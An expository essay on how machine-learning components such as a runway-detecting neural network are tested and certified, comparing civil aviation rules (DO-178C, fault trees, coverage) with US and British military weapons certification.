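# Testing and Certifying Machine-Learning Components in Safety-Critical Systems

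## What certification asks for, and what machine learning changes

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or destroy the vehicle, such as an airliner's flight controls or a missile's fuze. Before such a system goes into use, an authority has to certify it, which means formally deciding that it meets stated safety requirements. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) summarizes the central demand in European civil aviation as a requirement that equipment do its intended job safely in every foreseeable operating and environmental condition.

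Two kinds of checking support that decision. In verification, engineers check whether a system meets its written requirements. In validation, they check whether those requirements describe what people need in real use. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, keep the same distinction for systems trained on data. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of "validation data", by which they mean examples for tuning a model during training. That is a different thing.)

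The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published in 2024, lays out the usual order of work. Engineers start with requirements for the aircraft and use them to derive requirements for each system, then for each item of software or hardware. They design the item, then verify the item, the system and the aircraft in turn. Whole-system testing comes last. People try the complete product, with its users, in the conditions where it will operate, because parts that pass their own tests can still fail together.

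### A network that finds the runway

In vision-based landing, a camera on the aircraft photographs the runway during the approach, and software estimates the aircraft's position from the image. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. A neural network draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds features such as the runway's four corners inside that box, and a geometric calculation without machine learning turns the corners into a position. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) places such a subsystem alongside satellite navigation and the radio-based instrument landing system.

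*Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) reports that the FAA ran a joint project with the avionics company Daedalean to study and flight-test a runway guidance system of this kind. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses another as a worked example in its 2024 guidance on machine learning.

Suppose the corner-finder always stays within a written tolerance of three pixels, and the geometric calculation returns the right answer for whatever corners it receives. Both parts pass, but together they can place the aircraft hundreds of metres from its true position. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a typical approach and camera, corner errors above two pixels may cause position errors of that size, mostly along the direction of flight.

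A rough calculation shows why. In an image 1,024 pixels across with a 60-degree field of view, as in LARD 2.0, a runway 45 metres wide covers about seven pixels from 6 kilometres away. Distance is inversely proportional to apparent width, so a one-pixel error in width shifts the estimated distance by about a seventh, or some 900 metres. A real system uses all four corners and the runway's known length, so its error should usually be smaller. Verification succeeded even though validation failed, because the fault is in the three-pixel tolerance and no test of either part against its own specification would expose it.

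By the same arithmetic, pixel errors are nearly harmless close to the runway. At 280 metres, the runway is about 140 pixels wide in the image, and a one-pixel mistake produces a two-metre error. The danger at that distance is a gross error that looks plausible, such as marking the corners of the wrong one of two parallel runways. On a normal three-degree descent, the aircraft is then about 30 metres up and roughly ten seconds from touchdown. If the flight controls follow the camera and nothing flags the mistake, the result could be catastrophic.

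### How engineers make a learned component

A learned component is a part whose behaviour engineers set by training it on data instead of writing out its rules. The first step is to assemble the data. For example, Bougacha and colleagues generated about 110,000 synthetic images of approaches to 260 airports, using three virtual globes and two flight simulators, and their software labelled the runways visible in each image. They reserved about half of the airports for testing, so that no runway in the test had appeared in training.

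Engineers then choose a network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations containing many adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a program runs images through the network, compares the outputs with the labels, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. When the engineers are satisfied, they fix the weights, and the network then calculates outputs for images that were not in its training data.

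The network that Valentin and colleagues built is small enough to describe. It divides an image into 256 square patches and computes 384 numbers for each. From those numbers it scores every patch against each of the four corners, and converts the scores for a given corner into proportions that add up to one. The predicted corner is the average of the patch centres, weighted by those proportions:

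$$(\hat u_k, \hat v_k) = \sum_{p=1}^{256} \alpha_{pk}\, c_p$$

Here $c_p$ is the centre of patch $p$ and $\alpha_{pk}$ is that patch's share of the weight for corner $k$. The shares for each corner always add up to one, so the formula always yields four points inside the picture, even for an image of open sea. Any warning that no runway is present must therefore come from outside the formula, and Valentin and colleagues add a separate monitor for that purpose.

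### Four assumptions under strain

According to the FAA's roadmap, conventional aviation assurance is based on the premise that a designer can explain every aspect of a design. In practice, this premise is applied through four working assumptions, all of which are harder to maintain for a trained network.

Engineers are supposed to write a requirement for every behaviour. For the runway network, they can still write the top-level one, such as locating the corners to within two pixels in clear daylight, but they can't write the rules beneath it that determine which grey pixels count as the edge of a runway. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that teams usually turn to machine learning for this reason, since a network can learn from examples where nobody can complete the specification. Some of what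 used to be in the requirements is therefore now in the data. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) added that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and the learning process behind it.

Certifiers also expect to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and each line back to the requirement that justifies it. Tracing backward exposes functions that nobody asked for. But no single weight in a network implements a requirement, and a reviewer can learn very little from reading the weights. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that a machine-learning model cannot meet the traceability objectives of DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. It finds a way around the problem at level D, near the bottom of aviation's scale of rigour, where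 the standard drops its objectives for low-level requirements. That may help with an advisory display, but not with a system that could crash the aircraft.

The third assumption is that test coverage shows how thorough the testing was. When engineers test ordinary software, they record which statements and branches the tests have executed. A line that never ran is a sign of a missing test or of code with no purpose. A neural network performs essentially the same calculation on every image, using every neuron, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can reach 100 per cent coverage. This kind of coverage therefore no longer distinguishes thorough testing from a token effort. Testers have to measure how well they have covered the possible inputs instead, which is much harder.

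Finally, certification presumes a fixed design, so that the system in service is the one the authority examined. Whether a machine-learning component meets this condition depends on when it stops learning. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. Developers can put a frozen component through assurance once, before it enters service, and may later retrain it on data from real flights, provided that each new version goes through assurance again. For a component that keeps learning, nobody can qualify every version. Assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, and the FAA treats that as a research topic that may need new regulations. The draft aviation standard for machine learning, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), excludes such components.

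So this is the only one of the four assumptions that engineers can restore by choice, and the runway network in this example is frozen. But Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that small numerical differences can arise when developers move a network from the powerful computers used for training to the limited hardware on board. The scenes in front of the camera can also change after the weights are frozen.

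### Operational domain and distribution shift

If testers must cover inputs instead of code, they need to know which inputs to test. They get this from the operational domain, the stated range of conditions for which engineers designed the system, which can include limits on weather, geography and time of day. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that European guidance has one domain for the whole system and a separate one for the learned component.

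Bougacha and colleagues give theirs in numbers. The aircraft is between 6,000 and 280 metres from the runway threshold, within 3 degrees of the centreline, and on a descent path between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. Its nose points no more than 15 degrees down or 5 degrees up. It may bank up to 30 degrees at the far end of that distance range, but only 10 degrees within the last 2.5 kilometres. The weather is ideal, and the runway has the painted stripes that mark the threshold of a major runway.

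These limits are written down, but the network does not necessarily operate only within them. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector to find only runways inside the domain, then tested it on images that also contained 8,178 runways just outside. It detected more than half of the runways outside the domain, which they interpreted as good generalisation. For a certifier, this also means that the component can keep giving answers after the aircraft has left the conditions covered by the evidence, so something else has to enforce the boundary.

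Distribution shift, a separate problem, is a difference between the data used to train or test a component and the data it receives in use. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports and tested it on real images from eight other airports, 200 taken by day and 200 by night. On a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards boxes closely matching the runway's true outline, the detector scored 58.60 by day and 15.21 by night. When the researchers added simulated images to the training data, half of them night scenes, the best night score rose to 43.75. This recovered most of the loss, but the same model scored 67.50 by day, which left a gap of almost 24 points.

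Dario and colleagues reserve the term "out-of-distribution" for inputs that are inside a system's stated domain but outside its training data. For a runway detector trained on daytime images, a night image is out-of-distribution if the stated domain includes night, and the detector will probably miss the runway. If the domain is limited to daylight, a night image violates it, and the system should refuse to operate.

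They also distinguish shifts in how a scene looks, such as new lighting or a different camera, from shifts in what it contains, such as an unfamiliar kind of object. Changes in appearance can be subtle. In the LARD 2.0 experiments, a detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images of the same kinds of approach from every other source. A test set drawn only from X-Plane would not have revealed this weakness.

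Dario and colleagues stress that a network can fail on images that resemble its training set and succeed on some that don't. Distance from the training data is therefore only a rough warning sign of error and can't replace measuring the error itself.

### The Statement of Concerns

On 30 April 2021, two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, documented these gaps. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), subtitled *Statement of Concerns*, assesses whether existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems are compatible with machine learning. EUROCAE published the same document as *ER-022* (2021) and described it as a gap analysis. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reports its conclusion that existing standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical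 systems.

Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the concerns. Existing assurance methods do not suit specifications that consist of data. Requirements and traceability become hard to apply, and gaps in the training data can produce unintended behaviour that ordinary checks may not catch. Designers and users may be unable to interpret what the component does. Finally, engineers have to fit the component's probabilistic performance figures into aircraft systems that they otherwise treat as deterministic. Combining the corner-finder with the geometric calculation poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

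It was not the first such list. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, a research consortium, had reported on machine learning in May 2020. In March 2021, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, from a working group in Toulouse, had named seven main challenges, including resilience and robustness. The Statement carries more weight because regulators on both sides of the Atlantic already accept standards from the bodies that issued it as ways of showing compliance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, both the FAA and EASA have endorsed its concerns.

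Agreeing on a remedy has taken much longer. In August 2025 the joint committee aimed to publish the follow-on standard, ED-324, in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

### The evidence a certifier can use

The certifier still has to decide whether to approve the runway network, with or without a finished standard. The evidence could include test results from a sample of images or flight hours, and records of how the developers chose their data and trained the network. It may also include mathematical proofs about the network or about a simpler guard that monitors it. Pilots and engineers can run trials in simulators and in the air, and once similar systems are flying, there will be service records and accident reports. The certifier has to judge what each kind of evidence can and cannot show about an undetected wrong position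 near the ground.

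## How civil aircraft are certified: hazard analysis, development records and flight tests

Authorities have approved conventional airliners for decades based on analysis, development records and tests. A neural network that finds runways would have to go through the same process, because the aircraft using it still needs a certificate.

### Agreeing on the rules

A manufacturer starts by applying to an authority such as the FAA for a type certificate, which approves the design of a new aircraft model. The authority consults the manufacturer and sets the certification basis, which is the set of applicable regulations plus any special conditions for the particular aircraft (Rushby, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, 2011). The manufacturer then proposes its means of compliance, or how it will show that the aircraft meets these requirements.

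Section 25.1309 is the main US rule for systems on large airliners. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised it so that assessments of different systems, including flight controls and engines, follow the same criteria. The FAA's companion guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to comply. Manufacturers may propose another, but the FAA advises them to get agreement early.

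### Hazards and probability targets

Early in the design, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one failed. A function can stop, give wrong results, or act when it shouldn't, and Rushby notes that the last two are often more serious than a loss of function. Engineers therefore classify a loss of landing guidance separately from undetected wrong guidance. If the guidance switches off with a warning, the pilots can usually climb away and try again, but if it gives a wrong position in fog with no warning and the autopilot follows it, the aircraft may hit the ground.

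The FAA uses five severity classes and allows lower probabilities for worse outcomes. The last column of the table gives the assurance level, a measure of development rigour.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability | Per flight hour, roughly | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | $10^{-9}$ or less | A |
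| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | $10^{-7}$ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | Remote | $10^{-5}$ or less | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | Probable | $10^{-3}$ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit | E |

"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the failure to happen during the whole working life of every aircraft of that type. The figure of one in a billion comes from the British authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. It put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and blamed system faults for a tenth of them. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share:

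$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

Rushby gives a second derivation, based on a hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If a hundred failure conditions each occurred once per billion hours, that fleet would suffer about one catastrophe. But some modern types have thousands of aircraft, and a fleet of 5,000 with the same hours per aircraft and the same failure rates would suffer about 50. Real fleets do far better, presumably because most failure conditions occur much less often than the limit allows. The FAA kept the old figures because safety in service has been acceptable, and it states that they are not goals for the accident rate.

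Besides meeting the probability limit, a design must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, with narrow exceptions for physically implausible ones. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, the applicant can't dismiss it by calculating that its probability is one in a billion.

The guidance also rules out two ways of understating the risk. When a failure matters only during landing, engineers have to meet the target for each landing and can't average the risk over a ten-hour flight. If the aircraft's approval covers landing in fog, they should usually assume there is fog.

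### A fault tree with two channels

Three industry standards guide how engineers divide these targets among the aircraft's parts. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and systems, from the first requirements down to individual items of hardware and software. ARP4761A describes safety assessment methods that engineers use throughout that development. DO-178C applies once a requirement is assigned to software. The FAA recognises all three as acceptable methods, though none is a regulation. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds advice on applying that standard.

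One of the methods in ARP4761A is the fault tree. Engineers start from the failure they want to prevent and work backward to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must happen together, provided those failures are independent, and add the probabilities when any one of several failures would be enough.

A conventional landing system might have two channels, each with its own satellite receiver and computer. Each channel calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct path to the runway. If the two disagree, a comparator warns the pilots, who abandon the approach. If each channel had a one in 100,000 chance (an invented figure) of giving a wrong answer during a landing, one channel alone would miss the one-in-a-billion target by a factor of 10,000.

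With both installed, a catastrophe requires either that both channels are wrong, or that one is wrong and the comparator has already failed. If $p$ is the chance that a given channel is wrong and $c$ is the chance that the comparator has failed, then

$$P \approx p^2 + 2pc$$

This is slightly pessimistic, because two wrong channels would often disagree and set off the warning. Suppose the comparator fails once per million hours and tests itself before every 2.5-hour flight. By landing, $c$ is $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$. The first term is then $10^{-10}$ and the second is $5 \times 10^{-11}$, so the pair meets the target by a wide margin.

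| Design | Both channels wrong independently | One wrong, comparator failed | Shared cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator tested every flight | $10^{-10}$ | $5 \times 10^{-11}$ | none | $1.5 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Comparator checked every 1,000 hours | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-8}$ | none | about $10^{-8}$ |
| Tested every flight, one runway database | $10^{-10}$ | $5 \times 10^{-11}$ | $10^{-8}$ | about $10^{-8}$ |

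In the second design, only a mechanic's check reveals a broken comparator. The comparator has, on average, a 1 in 2,000 chance of being broken on any given flight, and the system misses the target by a factor of ten even though every part is as reliable as before. The FAA calls this kind of hidden fault a latent failure and asks manufacturers to eliminate latent failures where practical.

The third design fails because both channels take the runway's coordinates from one database. If an entry is wrong, both calculate the same wrong path and the comparator detects no difference. If only one in a thousand of a channel's wrong answers came from database errors, the chance of both channels being wrong would be $10^{-8}$, again ten times too high. To meet the target, that share would have to be below about one in 12,000.

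Even that wouldn't be enough. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless engineers can show they are independent, so the ban on single failures causing a catastrophe applies to the wrong entry. The designers would need to separate the data sources or add a check that catches the error.

Engineers look for shared causes of failure in three ways. They inspect each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours. They study outside events such as fires, bird strikes and burst tyres. In common mode analysis, they look for mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance that could make several channels fail at once. Two programs written by separate teams from the same wrong requirement would fail this analysis, and so might two runway networks trained on the same mislabelled images.

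### Why software gets a level and no failure rate

The random failures in a fault tree are mostly hardware failures. Parts wear out or break, and manufacturers can estimate how often from records of similar parts. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming mistake is in every copy from the first day and produces a wrong result whenever a particular combination of inputs arrives. Installing a second copy doesn't help, because both copies fail on the same input. To assign a failure rate to an undiscovered mistake, engineers would need to know how often flights will trigger it.

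The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical. It therefore accepts development assurance, a set of planned steps to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous those steps must be. The one-in-a-billion target still applies to catastrophic failure of the system, and engineers use hardware failure rates to calculate whether they meet it. For software that could cause such a failure, they must meet the level A objectives.

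A system's architecture can change the levels assigned to its items. If two independently developed items would both have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe, ARP4754B allows engineers to develop both to level B, or one to level A and the other to a level as low as C.

DO-178C replaced the 1992 standard DO-178B in December 2011, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools, counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B and 62 at level C. Levels A and B differ more in how many objectives require checking by someone independent of the developer, with 33 at level A, 21 at level B and 8 at level C. Rapita prints the failure rates for each severity class beside these counts, but DO-178C contains no promise that meeting the 71 objectives will limit failures to one per billion hours.

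### Tracing requirements to code and tests

Suppose the hazard assessment leads to a system requirement that landing guidance must not act on an unconfirmed camera position. Engineers turn this into a software requirement: switch guidance on only if the camera position is valid and either satellite navigation or the radio landing beam agrees with it. A programmer might write:

```
guidance_on := false;
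if camera_valid and (satellite_agrees or beam_agrees) then
   guidance_on := true;
end if;
```

Developers record links from each system requirement to its software requirements, and from each software requirement to its code and tests. If a programmer adds a feature that no higher-level requirement covers, such as a timeout, they document it as a derived requirement and send it to the safety engineers for review.

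Testers write their tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the three coverage measures that aviation uses. The first is statement coverage, in which every statement runs at least once, and Levels A to C require it. The second is decision coverage, in which every decision comes out both true and false, and Levels A and B require it as well.

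Statement coverage and decision coverage are weak criteria. In the example, one test with all three conditions true runs every statement, and a second with all three false completes decision coverage. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", an error that could let guidance switch on with an invalid camera position.

Modified condition/decision coverage, which only level A requires, closes this gap. Testers have to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests are enough here:

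| Test | Camera valid | Satellite agrees | Beam agrees | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | on |
| 2 | false | true | false | off |
| 3 | true | false | false | off |
| 4 | true | false | true | on |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the camera, tests 1 and 3 only in the satellite check, and tests 3 and 4 only in the beam. With the mistaken "or", guidance would come on in test 2 and the tester would see the fault.

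A decision with $n$ conditions needs at least $n+1$ tests by this method, against $2^n$ to test every possible combination. Hayhurst and colleagues report that the level A software in five pieces of airliner equipment contained about 20,000 logical expressions. About 81 per cent of these had a single condition, but two of them had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at a hundred tests a second would take almost 22 years, while this method could need as few as 37 tests.

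Besides exposing untested or purposeless code, measuring coverage forces people to write detailed requirements, as Rushby points out. Testers can reach high coverage from the requirements alone only if those requirements are about as detailed as the code. Measuring coverage of a neural network provides none of these benefits.

But coverage can't show that a requirement is right. The three-pixel tolerance in the runway example would pass all of these checks. According to Rushby, essentially all known failures of flight software came from faulty requirements, and none from programming errors.

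### Integration and flight tests

Engineers next load the software onto its own hardware, connect the systems in laboratories and test them together on the ground and in the air. The FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines because, Rushby explains, many hazards come from unexpected interactions between systems that seemed separate. He cites an incident in which the slats, panels on the front of the wings that add lift at low speed, retracted during take-off because of false signals that the engines' thrust reversers had unlatched.

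Tests also check the safety analysis. If engineers assume that pilots will notice a failure and respond in time, specialists review that assumption and may test it in a simulator or in flight. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error, so this part of the argument relies on judgement and trials. Congress gave the FAA instructions after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and the agency's 2024 guidance therefore puts more emphasis on documenting how quickly pilots respond.

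For landing guidance, test pilots would fly repeated approaches and compare the system's position estimate with an accurate independent measurement. These flights could well expose the three-pixel mistake, because they check the final position estimate rather than the output of one part. But a flight-test programme lasts thousands of hours, so it can't directly demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours. Some manufacturers may fly fewer tests in future. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) expects benefits from replacing some tests with virtual assessments, according to Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner*.

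When the evidence is complete, the authority decides whether the design complies, although manufacturers' engineers do much of the checking on the FAA's behalf.

### After delivery

Approval depends on how airlines maintain the aircraft. If a safety calculation assumes that a mechanic checks the comparator every 100 hours, that interval can become a certification maintenance requirement, a mandatory limit attached to the type certificate. Airlines may sometimes fly with equipment they know is broken, but the safety analysis can limit how long they do so. Anyone who modifies the design has to at least assess how the change affects the original safety analysis.

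Manufacturers can also use service data to revise cautious assumptions, for example by extending the time between checks. Investigators examine accidents and incidents, and their findings lead to changes in standards and later designs. Rushby considers this learning from experience one reason the regime has worked.

### Whether rigour produces reliability

The targets are probabilities, but DO-178C calls for evidence that software correctly implements its requirements, with more evidence at higher levels. Nobody has shown that meeting the level A objectives yields a rate of one failure per billion hours, or even that level A software fails less often than level C software. Rushby notes that companies don't publish their internal data, so outsiders learn about defects mainly from incident reports.

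Defenders of the regime cite the service record. When Rushby wrote, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to software error. Software had also prevented accidents. Crashes in which disoriented pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground had caused half of all aviation deaths until improved ground-proximity warnings largely eliminated them.

That is strong evidence that the whole system of aircraft safety works, but weaker evidence for the one-in-a-billion figure. Rushby lists one accident with serious injuries and several other incidents that involved software, some with flaws he calls "egregious". He estimates from the software's limited flight hours that recent software may fail about once in ten million hours, or more often, though not all of those failures would be catastrophic. The 737 MAX crashes, in which software followed flawed requirements, came later.

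He also offers a way to connect rigour with probability, building on earlier work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood. Development assurance can raise confidence that a program is perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure. Since a perfect program doesn't fail,

$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{imperfect}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{imperfect})$$

Suppose the overall figure is $10^{-7}$. Rushby thinks it plausible that the extensive testing of complete systems and aircraft, for which developers take no credit under the standard, holds the last term below $10^{-3}$. The chance that the development process leaves an imperfection would then be about $10^{-4}$, far higher than the $10^{-9}$ that a literal reading would require. By these rough estimates, whole-system testing deserves a large share of the credit for the overall figure.

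Experienced companies, slow changes in design and close supervision of suppliers may also have contributed to the safety record. A new supplier that met every DO-178C objective would not automatically match that record. There is even less reason to expect a learned component to match it, because it can't meet the traceability objectives that partly account for the record.

Specialists disagree about whether to assign software a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to applying the statistics of random hardware failures to programs. They note that IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard, accepts the practice while DO-178C rejects it. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their counterexamples break the conditions of the statistical model, which treats each run as an independent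 trial with a fixed chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini also defend statistical reasoning, but they accept that nobody can demonstrate the highest levels of reliability before a system enters service.

Ladkin, Littlewood and Strigini have the stronger argument in principle. Even an entirely predictable program meets unpredictable situations in flight, so it can still have a failure rate in a given use. But for level A software, the authority has to decide before anyone has enough flight hours to measure that rate.

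## How weapons are certified: realistic trials, live fire and nuclear safety limits

Military authorities also have to approve systems before they have run long enough to measure a failure rate. Their task is harder because an enemy will be trying to make the weapon fail. In the United States, no single certificate covers a whole weapon the way a type certificate covers an airliner. Separate offices decide whether the weapon works in combat, whether the aircraft carrying it can fly safely, and whether its explosives are safe to handle.

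Suppose the Army wants a drone that carries a small missile. A camera in the missile's nose feeds a neural network trained on labelled images to pick out armoured vehicles. This weapon would have to pass all of these reviews, and each could catch a fault that the others would miss.

### From the test range to ordinary troops

Engineers do developmental testing while they are still designing a weapon, to find faults and check that it meets its specifications. To test an anti-tank missile, for example, they would shake its camera, chill its battery, and fire it at a parked tank on an instrumented range in clear weather. Because they change one condition at a time, they can usually trace a miss to its cause. They learn much less about how the missile performs when a soldier with two weeks' training has to launch it without their help.

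Operational testing is meant to fill that gap. US law defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether typical military users can use the weapon in combat. Ordinary troops would launch the drone at night while an opposing force hid its vehicles under nets, set out decoys and jammed the radio link. Testers assess whether the troops accomplish their mission as well as whether the weapon hits its target, because a missile that hits nine tanks in ten is little use if the tanks leave during the four minutes the crew needs to set it up.

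A major programme generally can't go into full-rate production until it has completed this testing. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, usually called the Pentagon test office, approves the test plans for these programmes and reports the results to Congress.

The Navy's P-8A Poseidon, a submarine-hunting aircraft based on the Boeing 737, met its main specifications but still fell short in these trials. Its key performance parameters, the requirements that matter most when officials decide whether a programme continues, included reliability, radios, self-protection, and how many torpedoes and sonobuoys (floating listening devices) it could carry. None required the aircraft to find a submarine, and Michael Gilmore, then director of the Pentagon test office, pointed out that an aircraft that couldn't find one could have met them all.

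Navy crews flew the operational test between September 2012 and March 2013. The test office judged the P-8A effective at searching a small area once another source had indicated a submarine there, but ineffective at reconnaissance and at searching wide areas of ocean. The Navy had already planned to add a wide-area search system later, so that shortfall was not a complete surprise, and it deployed the aircraft in 2013. Still, the gap was a failure of validation, like the three-pixel tolerance in the runway example, and more developmental testing against the same parameters would not have exposed it.

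### Live fire

Testers in an operational trial can't shoot real missiles at crewed vehicles, so they usually calculate or simulate who would have died. Congress required live-fire testing by law in the 1980s, after a dispute over whether the Army had tested its Bradley infantry carrier realistically. In live-fire tests, testers fire the munitions an enemy would probably use at a system loaded for combat with fuel and ammunition. They begin with single parts and pieces of armour, then usually work up to the complete vehicle.

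These shots reveal chains of damage that may not be apparent from a drawing. A fragment that barely penetrates the hull can cut a hydraulic line, the spraying fluid can catch fire, and the fire can reach the ammunition. The Army later gave the Bradley more armour and an inner lining to catch fragments.

Testers also fire the weapon at real targets to measure its lethality. Suppose the missile's network recognises tanks reliably but steers toward the centre of the tank's image, where the armour is thickest. In an operational trial with dummy warheads, testers would record a hit each time, and only a live warhead would show that the tank survived. But live fire against tanks doesn't test whether the network would also attack a tractor.

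### Airworthiness and the risk matrix

The US armed services certify their own aircraft, taking most of their criteria from the handbook MIL-HDBK-516. It covers structures, propulsion, flight controls, software and many other areas, and describes ways to demonstrate compliance with each criterion. Engineers select the criteria that apply to each aircraft. For a drone, they would omit the criteria for cockpit exits and pay more attention to what the aircraft does when it loses its radio link.

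Airworthiness concerns safe flight within stated limits. Engineers would ask whether the missile might strike the wing on release, or whether its weight on one side could make the drone uncontrollable. Soldiers in an operational test might never encounter either fault if it occurred only at an unusual speed. A drone may also be airworthy but unable to find a tank.

System safety engineers use the standard MIL-STD-882 to assess the whole weapon, from storage to disposal. They list the hazards, rate the severity and probability of each, and use a matrix to find the level of risk. The standard's example probabilities cover the lifetime of a single item.

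| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

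"Catastrophic" includes any death, which is a broader class than in civil aviation. The more important difference is that the matrix determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk, rather than setting a pass mark. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, a serious one goes to the executive who oversees a group of programmes, and a high one goes to the service's top acquisition official.

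Consider a military aircraft that flies 10,000 hours in its life and has a landing fault that would destroy it once in 100 million hours. The lifetime probability is

$$10^{-8} \times 10^{4} = 10^{-4}$$

This counts as "remote", so the risk is rated serious and an official may accept it. A civil authority would reject the same fault because it is ten times more likely than the limit of one per billion hours. One reason for the military's flexibility is that troops who go without a weapon may also die. But the bands are wide. In a fleet of 100 drones, a catastrophic fault labelled "remote" could have anywhere from a 0.01 per cent to about a 10 per cent chance of happening at least once.

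MIL-STD-882 requires engineers to classify each software function by how much control it has and how bad its failure could be. It doesn't require a failure rate for software. If the missile's network chooses a target and nobody has time to intervene, the network falls in the most critical class. The engineers then have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run thorough safety tests.

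They can run the tests on a trained network but can't usefully inspect its code. When work is incomplete in this way, the standard requires the programme to record the software's contribution to risk as high, then either complete the analysis or ask the responsible official to accept a high risk. A learned component that would not meet the traceability objectives in civil aviation can therefore enter military service if that official accepts the risk.

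### Weapon safety review

Separate specialist boards review explosives. The Navy set up its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board after a fire on the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal in July 1967. An electrical surge launched a Zuni rocket across the flight deck into a parked, fuelled aircraft, and 134 people died. Two precautions should have kept the rocket from firing, but crews had adopted shortcuts that together defeated both.

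Boards like this one examine storage, handling, loading and firing. They pay particular attention to the fuze, which determines when the warhead explodes. Under the US design standard for fuzes, at least two independent features must keep it from arming, and each must be released by a different physical condition, such as launch acceleration. The chance of a safety failure before the intended arming sequence begins must be no more than one in a million.

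This rule doesn't depend on the network. If the network wrongly detects a tank while the missile is still in its crate, the fuze should stay safe because the missile has not been launched. Engineers can verify that with conventional methods. Once the missile has flown a safe distance and armed itself, though, the fuze does not protect against a wrong choice of target.

### A British comparison

British practice relies more on a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The contractor must explain why the evidence supports that claim and reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which applies across the ministry's uses of AI and makes senior officers responsible for them. Teams must address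 safety, security and ethical risks from the first plans through to disposal.

A safety case can suit a learned component better than a checklist that requires traceable code, because the developer may argue from other evidence. But it depends heavily on the people who write and read it. The Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case, yet in 2006 one of the aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had missed the hazard and had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

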